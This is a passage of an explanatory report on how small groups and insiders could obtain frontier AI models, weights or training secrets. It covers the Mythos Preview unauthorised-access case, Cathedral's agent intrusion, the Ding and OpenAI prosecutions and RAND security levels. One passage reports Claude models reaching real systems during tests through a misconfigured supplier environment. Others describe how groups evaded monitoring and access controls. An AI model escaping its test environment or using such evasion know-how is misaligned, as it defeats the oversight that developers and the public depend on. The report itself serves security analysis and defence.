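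|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 15.9 years |
| Factor of 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| Factor of 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 2.8 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate a yearly improvement of a factor of 3, and Marin's recent experience is closer to a factor of 10. The factor of 1.5 assumes that a research ban would halve the factor of 3, which is only a guess at how well a ban might work. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make the controls obsolete with little warning.

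Four or five years could still be valuable if governments and companies used them to repair vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or develop better safeguards. Building the system of controls would take some of that time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford research group, estimates that governments could check AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

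The delay would apply only to unpublished models. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and when they wrote the draft they thought existing models were not dangerous enough to justify such controls. GLM 5.3's success against Firefox, less than a year later, makes that judgement harder to defend.

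## Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor and a restricted model

Chip controls don't stop a group from using a model on its developer's computers. In April 2026 a small group of AI enthusiasts reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview this way, though Anthropic had kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. One member of the group worked for a contractor that tests Anthropic's models.

### A model for about fifty organisations

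Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that in tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning it had written working exploits. If Anthropic released the model, attackers could do the same.

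The company instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. They were meant to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

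### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. The channel collects information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that the group used the login details of the member who worked for the contractor. Information leaked from another supplier, the AI recruitment company Mercor, helped them find the model. The group used it regularly for two weeks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that they still had access when the story came out.

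Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems a supplier uses for its work with Anthropic. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm in its statement who the users were, how they got in or how long they had had access.

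Those details come from Bloomberg's one unnamed source, who supported them with screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, a member of the group supplied both. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody had access in late April, but weaker evidence of what the group had done with the model, because a member has reason to make the group look harmless. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

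By all accounts, the group did not use the model for hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The accounts differ on why. The Next Web reports that the members described themselves as curious, while SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Both may be true, but only SiliconANGLE's explanation would mean that Anthropic's monitoring deterred them from hacking.

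Accounts also differ on whom the contractor's employee let in. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they were colleagues, whereas the other accounts describe people from the Discord channel. Most of the reporting supports the second version, which is more worrying because a single insider would have been enough to bring in a group of outsiders. In the first version, several insiders misused a supplier's access.

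Anthropic announced changes to its security practices that August in response to different incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. These cases also involved a supplier, whose test environment had been set up incorrectly and gave the models access to the internet.

### Using someone else's chips

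The group needed only ordinary computers with an internet connection, because Mythos Preview ran in a data centre. If it had obtained the weights instead, the group would have had to find or rent a server like the one GLM 5.3 needs and set up the model without help. The supplier's environment gave it access to a working system that Anthropic's engineers maintained.

But the group couldn't copy the model's weights, remove its safeguards by further training or keep it running after Anthropic switched it off. In June 2026, after a US government order, Anthropic shut down its Mythos models even for many legitimate users. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, 200 firms kept access. A group with access like the Discord users' could lose it just as suddenly.

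### Service, weights and know-how

An insider can give a group access to a model, a copy of its weights, or knowledge of how the developer made it. The table compares what the group would gain from each.

| | Use through a service | Model weights | Technical know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the developer or supplier withdraws it | As long as somebody keeps the file, though newer models overtake it | Until better methods replace it |
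| What the developer can see | Requests and answers, if it monitors them | Nothing, once the group runs its own copy | Nothing, unless the group publishes or sells a model |
| How far it can spread | Members can share a login, but heavy use attracts attention | Anyone with the file can make perfect copies | Documents spread easily, practical skill slowly |
| Hardware the group needs | An ordinary computer | One or more servers | Enough chips to train a model |

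A group's access to a service may be short, but the group can keep whatever the model produces. The Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3 limited each attempt at an exploit to 48 hours. Two weeks would be enough for seven such attempts, and a more capable model might need less time. If the Discord group had wanted exploits, it could have had several before anybody closed the account. Fortune (2026) described this speed as a bigger problem than the unauthorised access itself, because defenders may not be able to keep up.

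Copying the model's skills through the service would be much harder. At 115 tokens a second, the speed of Z.ai's hosted GLM 5.3, one conversation would take 13 months to produce the 4 billion tokens used to distil DeepSeek-R1. A group with two weeks would have to run 29 conversations at once, day and night. Anthropic or the supplier would have a good chance of noticing. The group would also still need chips to train its own model on the text.

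A developer's ability to see misuse depends on whose account it is watching. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China's embassy called this claim "unfounded speculation". Monitoring stopped the hackers, but Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Anthropic shut down the accounts after a few of the break-ins had succeeded.

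Misuse is harder to spot when the account belongs to a company that tests models, since testers may send dangerous requests as part of their job. The Discord group was apparently cautious anyway. Monitoring can deter a group like that even when it catches nobody, because people who want to keep their access have to avoid the most harmful uses. A group that needs only one result and doesn't mind losing the account has less reason to hold back.

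Stolen weights lose value as other models improve. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model that can build complete exploits, came out about five months after Mythos Preview. A group that stole the Mythos Preview weights in April would therefore have had a head start of roughly five months, although Mythos Preview may still have been better at hacking. Five months is a long time for a group that already has a server and a plan, but a group that needs several months to get the model working might gain little over waiting for a downloadable one.

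Know-how is the slowest to use, because the group still has to train a model and needs people with the kind of practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never acquired. But a person who has learned a developer's methods can't be made to forget them, and can teach them to others.

### How suppliers widen the circle

An insider usually has access, authority and knowledge, but in the Mythos case these did not all have to come from one person. The contractor's employee provided access, the leak from Mercor provided knowledge about Anthropic that he may not have had, and nobody seems to have needed authority.

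Tom's Hardware reports that hackers stole about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data after getting in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Meta, another Mercor customer, paused its contracts after the theft. Anthropic could vet the companies it hires, but vetting every piece of software those companies use would be much harder.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If, for example, each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with 50 people and 95 percent with 3,000. This is why careful selection of staff can't fully protect a model that thousands of people can use.

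However, the member of the Discord group worked for a company that evaluates models, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have kept him out. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". Developers could do all their testing themselves, but then nobody outside would check their safety claims. They can instead give outside testers access only to the models those testers are currently working on, and monitor how the testers use them.

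Outsiders can also get in through a supplier's software, even if none of the supplier's staff are disloyal. In October 2026 the security company Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' software. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. By its account, the agents took less than 12 hours to reach salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, which lets them look for security flaws if they report them.

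Anthropic agrees that Cathedral reached some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but says that customers' conversations, source code and model weights stayed safe. It also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

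Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break in directly before it gave up and turned to the business software (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). If so, the whole effort took much longer than 12 hours, and Anthropic's own defences were stronger than its suppliers'. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every American company in its report. Alex Stamos, a security expert who works for the AI company Cognition, broadly agreed and called the risk from connecting outside software to a company's systems a huge problem for everyone (Europa Press, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic*, 2026).

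The salary records and staff messages that Cathedral's agents obtained can't be used to run a model, so the agents got less than the Discord group had. But a hostile group could use such records to work out which employees have access to important systems and which of them might accept a bribe.

### Hobbyists and terrorists

An unnamed US official worried that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could get into Anthropic, China might soon do the same. But Cathedral is a poor example of a small group. Tangermann reports that it had raised $160 million, more than five times what Aum spent on its nerve gas factory, and its founders could openly hire security specialists.

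The Discord group is a better comparison, since it apparently had neither money nor special equipment. Its success is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was easy to access at the time. But a forum about unreleased AI models attracts people who work with them, so it isn't surprising that one member had a useful job. Most terrorist groups lack that advantage. A jihadist group or a sect would have to recruit such a person or get one of its own members hired.

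A group might also deceive an insider. Someone who shares a login with fellow enthusiasts may have none of the motives that the IAEA lists for willing insiders. He may not think he is doing anything dangerous or know who everyone in the channel is. Background checks that look for debts or extremist views would probably miss him.

The public knows about this group because somebody showed the model to a journalist. People with a serious criminal purpose would have kept quiet, so the lack of a known terrorist case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have broken in, but he was guessing, and a state has far more ways to break in than a terrorist group.

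Terrorists may also have little use for a model like Mythos Preview. Boko Haram's AI units got the advice they wanted from chatbots that anyone can use. A restricted hacking model would be much more useful to ransomware gangs, because they already know how to make money from software flaws.

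## Prosecutions of Google and OpenAI engineers: insiders and technical secrets

The Discord group used a finished model, but an insider can also take knowledge of how a developer builds and trains its models. In the best-documented case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding stole thousands of pages about the supercomputers the company uses to train its AI. In October 2026, US prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a room where executives meet. He has pleaded not guilty.

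### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the graphics chips in its data centres. His job gave him access to confidential plans that the company showed only to staff who needed them. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. They cover the TPU (a chip that Google designed for AI), the machines that hold TPUs and graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. None includes model weights or a recipe for training a model.

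According to the indictment, the copying began on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 Ding was running his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

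Google discovered the copying on about 29 December 2023, 19 months after it began. The company used software to monitor files leaving its network, but Ding had avoided it. In early December, Google had noticed him moving other files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, but he didn't mention the earlier files.

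Google searched his network records only after learning that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Trial evidence showed that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he still had them after signing the statement.

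### The verdict and the sentence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they increased the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions for insufficient evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with state-controlled organisations. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets.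 By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026).

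Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company, Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them.

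Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That may be a reason for a short sentence, but it is also worrying for security. If a disorganised thief went unnoticed for 19 months at one of the world's richest technology companies, a careful one might never have been caught.

### The recorder at OpenAI

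OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. The company concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. The device's contents were encrypted. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company used its own AI models to try to identify the device.

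On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it. Prosecutors also say that he had searched for details of OpenAI's meeting rooms and calendars, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

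No court has ruled on these allegations. The latest public step is his plea of not guilty, which RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026) reported on 7 November, citing CNBC. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Nobody has publicly established who would have received the recordings or why. He is charged with intercepting speech or trying to, so prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

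An audio recorder can't copy model weights, which are far too large to pass on in speech. An hour of conversation is about 9,000 words, or roughly 54 kilobytes of text. The weights of GLM 5.3 at 4 bits per parameter take up about seven million times as much space. A recorder could capture a description of a training method if somebody in the room gave one, though executives may be more likely to discuss budgets and release dates.

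### What the secrets are worth without a data centre

Ding's files would be nearly useless to a small group. A Zhisuan document described Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform as something to "replicate and upgrade". Ten thousand H100s would cost more than eleven times what Aum Shinrikyo spent on its nerve gas factory. A group that rented chips instead wouldn't need plans for a supercomputer, since the cloud company would already have built one. The TPU designs are even less useful, because a group would have to persuade an advanced chip factory to make the chips.

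The software designs might help a mid-sized group. Exchanging data slowed Marin's chips considerably. If better communication software doubled the useful work they did, the same run would cost $10 million instead of $20 million at list prices. But Google wrote its software for its own machines, so adapting it would take good engineers.

A better training method is different because it helps anyone who trains a model, on any number of chips. Suppose a group has $2 million. At the price per operation of Marin's run, that buys 2.5×10²³ FLOP, about half of what Covenant-72B took. An insider then gives the group a method that makes training three times cheaper. Its money now goes as far as

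3 × (2.5×10²³) = 7.5×10²³ FLOP

would have gone before, over one and a half times Covenant-72B's total. The group hasn't bought a single extra chip. Alternatively, it could train the model it had originally planned for about $670,000 and spend the rest on something else.

The same method would make a hidden cluster of 100 H100s as useful as 300, so limits on chips would protect less than governments thought. If the method became public, every other group would gain too, and so would universities, companies and the people who defend computer systems.

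Costs are falling anyway, so the secret mainly saves the group time. If it cuts costs threefold, it saves one year when costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, and about six months when they fall by a factor of 10. Other developers may also discover the method themselves, as several did with reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A stolen secret is therefore most valuable to a group that can use it immediately.

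Most terrorist groups are not equipped to use a stolen training recipe. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that using one requires computing power, data and engineers. A group without these could still sell the recipe to somebody who has them.

They are more concerned about methods for post-training and for getting better results from a finished model, because these are cheap and work on models that anyone can download. All of GLM 5.3's improvement over GLM 5.2 came from post-training, which shows how much such methods can add. A group that learned how a leading developer does its post-training could apply the method to a published model. The group would still need practice tasks for the model and a fair number of chips, but far fewer chips than for training from scratch.

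### Who wanted the secrets

Neither case points to terrorism. Ding wanted to make money from a start-up, and the motive in the OpenAI case, if the allegations are true, is unknown. The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, who says Ding went on "a marketing spree" for investment. That kind of promotion makes a thief much easier to catch than one who quietly passes documents to a friend.

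Two prosecutions are too few to support a general rule, and they include only people who were caught or accused. Commercial buyers are also to be expected, because plans for a supercomputer are worth most to companies that can build one, and a company can offer an engineer a salary, shares and a respectable job title. A terrorist group can offer money, but it would be paying for something it probably couldn't use. It might do better with an insider who shares its beliefs or who thinks he is helping an ordinary company.

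### Why knowledge is harder to contain than weights

RAND had already published a study of how to protect model weights. The new one extends it to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. These include ideas for training, post-training and running a finished model, but not the weights or raw data.

The study combines a literature search with the judgement of 20 experts on AI and security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged whether attackers of five strengths could carry out each kind of attack, and whether a defender could prevent it. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted any security levels that were too weak or too strong. The results therefore reflect informed opinion from more than a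 year before publication, rather than measurements of real attacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, meaning ways for someone to get hold of an insight, in nine categories:

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 |
| Misusing existing login details | 3 |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 2 |
| Going around that system | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
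| Recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people | 7 |
| Gaining access to data or networks, including by surveillance | 9 |
| Getting physical access to equipment | 9 |
| Attacking through suppliers | 4 |

Most of these also threaten weights. Six are new, including former employees, conversations in which somebody draws out information, and people reading a screen over an employee's shoulder. The experts worried most about the human attacks. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed login details or badly configured systems, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

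A developer can keep weights on a few closely guarded servers, but engineers have to know about a method to use it, so an idea may be in code, documents, messages, slides and the memories of hundreds of people at once. Large engineering systems are harder to carry away, but the most valuable ideas are often short. The transformer, for example, was a major advance that someone could have explained in a casual conversation.

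Theft of knowledge also leaves fewer traces. Once Google became suspicious, it could reconstruct Ding's copying from its records. If he had instead memorised one important method and described it to Rongshu in person, Google would have had no record of it. Employees also have a right to use their general skills in a new job, and it can be hard to distinguish those skills from a former employer's secrets.

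### The five levels of protection

The study sets out five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of a certain strength:

| Level | Typical attackers | Rough size of the operation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, insiders | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
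| 4 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

An insider may have far less money and skill than a criminal gang, but belongs on level 3 because he already has access. The first two levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal rules about which information is secret, programmes to detect insider threats, separate networks and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably start on these measures now without becoming a different kind of company.

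If they are right, developers can protect their secrets against most terrorist groups at a tolerable cost. But level 3 assumes an attacker with a smaller budget than a group like Aum would have. Aum spent $30 million on one factory, three times the budget of a level 4 attacker. It lacked the other things that make level 4 attackers dangerous, such as state protection and a hundred experienced specialists, and it had a poor record with complicated projects, but a group needs only money to bribe an employee.

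### What vetting and compartments cost

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only what the job requires, so fewer people know a complete method. At the two highest levels, this means isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and who researchers may talk to. Protecting knowledge disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does, because much of researchers' work requires talking to each other but not opening a weights file.

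Secrecy of this kind kept Aum's leaders from getting help from most of their members. In a company, it could similarly lead a researcher to spend a month on a problem that a colleague in another compartment had already solved. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims, and for staff to notice when a colleague's project looks dangerous.

Restricting files to the staff who need them doesn't stop those staff from stealing them. Google had already restricted the files in all seven categories to staff whose work related to them, including Ding. A stricter system might have reduced how much he could take, but he would still have needed some of the files to do his job.

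Vetting at hiring would probably have missed him too, because he had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files, and the offer from Rongshu came after that. Regular checks on outside business interests would have had a better chance of catching him, since he publicly presented himself as the head of another company. Google's employment contract already forbade him to run a competing business, but such a rule does little unless the employer checks for violations.

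Both defendants are foreign nationals, but two cases provide almost no evidence about the millions of people who share their nationalities. Some companies may still be tempted to treat nationality as a warning sign. Even a good screening test mostly flags innocent people when thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff. The test will flag about 50 innocent people and at most one thief. If it counts foreign nationality as a warning sign, most of those 50 will be foreign nationals.

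The Ding prosecution raised the same concern. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he suspected that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if his start-ups had been outside China (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). He still let the case go ahead, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Law360). The theft was real, but the judge's doubts about the espionage charges show how easily a commercial crime can be presented as a threat from a hostile country.

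Even rules that don't mention nationality can affect some nationalities more than others. Google limits network access for employees who travel to certain countries, including China. This rule has a clear security purpose, and Google caught Ding moving files from China in December 2023. But the rule also makes family visits harder for Chinese staff than for most of their colleagues. Government-style vetting would be more restrictive, because US security clearances are generally open only to citizens.

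Excluding foreign engineers could also weaken security. Those who already know a developer's methods would take that knowledge elsewhere, perhaps to a competitor abroad. Exclusion could also cause resentment, which the IAEA lists among the motives of insiders. Checks on conduct avoid much of this problem. A company can require all employees to declare outside work, and it can investigate unusual file transfers regardless of who makes them. Such checks would have been enough to raise questions about Ding, but they would also put thousands of honest employees under closer surveillance.

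## Theft of model weights: RAND's security levels and company commitments

A small group could do little with the files Ding took from Google, because it would still have to pay for a supercomputer and a training run. Someone with stolen weights would need neither. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

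The gap is probably much wider for a newer model, since a frontier run would cost about $8 billion at Marin's price per operation. If the finished weights took up a terabyte, a thief could fit them on two servers with eight H100s each. Together the servers cost $544,000 at the release price, less than a ten-thousandth of the training cost.

A thief also avoids any safeguards that aren't part of the weights. Developers run separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and these stay on the developer's computers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

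### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The five security levels come from RAND's 2024 study, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted them to technical secrets. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from these interviews and published sources. The researchers looked for a real attack of each kind on any computer system, not just an AI developer's. Where they found none, they kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several knew of secret cases.

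Fifteen of the vectors are ordinary computer attacks, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords or finding a forgotten copy of the data. Seven involve physical access to equipment, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Five work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired. Another five are specific to AI, and some of these use a model's answers to imitate it instead of copying the file. The remaining six involve suppliers, eavesdropping and other unusual ways into data or networks.

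The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker. The ratings assume the target is an average technology company with only basic security, so they may overstate the danger to a well-defended developer. But they also cover only a single attempt, while several groups may try and only one has to succeed. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones.

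Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Restricted access, basic security training | None specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, records of all sensitive use, guarded data centres | None specified |
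| 3 | Leading criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Approval by more than one person, software that makes copying harder, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

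RAND thought nobody could reach level 5 in 2024. A later paper, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres. A developer that only wanted to keep terrorists and criminals out would not need level 5.

### Terrorists, gangs and insiders in one class

RAND put well-resourced terrorist organisations, crime syndicates and insiders in the same class because stopping them takes a similar investment, but they may not be equally capable. Ransomware gangs routinely break into companies, while Boko Haram needed foreign trainers to help it use chatbots. The ratings also reflect whichever member of the class is best at each attack, so a high score for bribery or breaking into software may not apply to terrorists.

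An insider can move a weak group from class 1 to class 3. A few hobbyists acting alone belong in class 1, and a company with level 2 security would probably keep them out. If one of the company's engineers joins them, level 2 is no longer enough, because it doesn't cover insider threats. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. By recruiting one engineer, the group gains what might otherwise take ten professional hackers several months to achieve.

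To hand over a model's weights, an insider needs access to the machines that store or run them, or the authority to get that access. Most employees can use a model without being able to read its weights, so they could give a group only the kind of access the Discord users had to Mythos Preview.

### Keeping the file inside

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights, since a thief will look for the least protected one. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expects developers to confine them to data centres.

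Developers can also give fewer people access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few, with some saying the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software could make it more practical. Researchers mostly need to ask a model questions, measure it or train it further, and a program can do these things for them without letting them read the full weights.

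Under two-person approval, an employee needs a colleague's consent to access the weights. This hinders a lone thief or a hacker who has stolen one person's login. It works less well if colleagues approve requests out of habit, or if the thief has a good excuse. In 2024, Anthropic also planned to make access temporary and to plant fake weights as decoys that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them (Anthropic 2026).

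Another defence uses the size of the file. If a developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights needs

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

to leave. That gives the security team more than a week to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, it would have less than three hours.

A low limit need not disrupt service to customers, because text takes up very little space. A server producing 115 tokens a second for each of 29 users, at about four bytes per token, would send out 13 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than two years. But a site with a thousand such servers would send out 13 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in 21 hours. A thief who used that whole allowance would cut off every customer and be noticed, while one who used a hundredth of it would need almost three months.

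Limits on outgoing data work less well at a site that does more than answer questions. A developer that trains one model across several data centres has to move huge files between them, and a theft could look like part of that traffic. RAND's experts were again split, with some calling the limits incredibly useful and others considering them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Network limits also can't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, so RAND recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices at level 3 and a ban on devices near the weights at level 4. Level 4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area. A technician who copied the memory would get meaningless data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but the technology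 was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic introduced stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they aim to prevent catastrophic misuse and stop people from obtaining the weights illicitly.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public account of which attackers these protections are meant to stop. These include most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections aren't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, or "sophisticated insiders".

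Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, so an engineer with no criminal skill would count. These insiders are the best placed to take the weights. Anthropic has controls that would hinder them, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and hourly logins for privileged accounts, but it does not claim that these would be enough to stop them.

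Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning those working for a government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by arguing that the danger from biological and chemical weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It says that a trick that defeats the safeguards is more likely to cause this than a theft is, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

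This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private, but much weaker if the thief publishes them. A single employee could then give everyone a model without safeguards, and nobody could take it back. The argument also depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download, because a theft makes less difference when the gap is only a few months.

By February 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason. It said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it had made so far. This explanation is more candid and more worrying, because it doesn't assume the theft would be harmless.

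Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to judge that a model dangerous enough to need ASL-3 was highly protected against non-state thieves before deploying it. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it won't commit to following the stricter industry recommendations alone, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development.

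The stricter recommendations are closer to what RAND envisioned. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests security roughly at RAND's level 4. Once AI can automate the work of leading researchers, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with maximum access, including its chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

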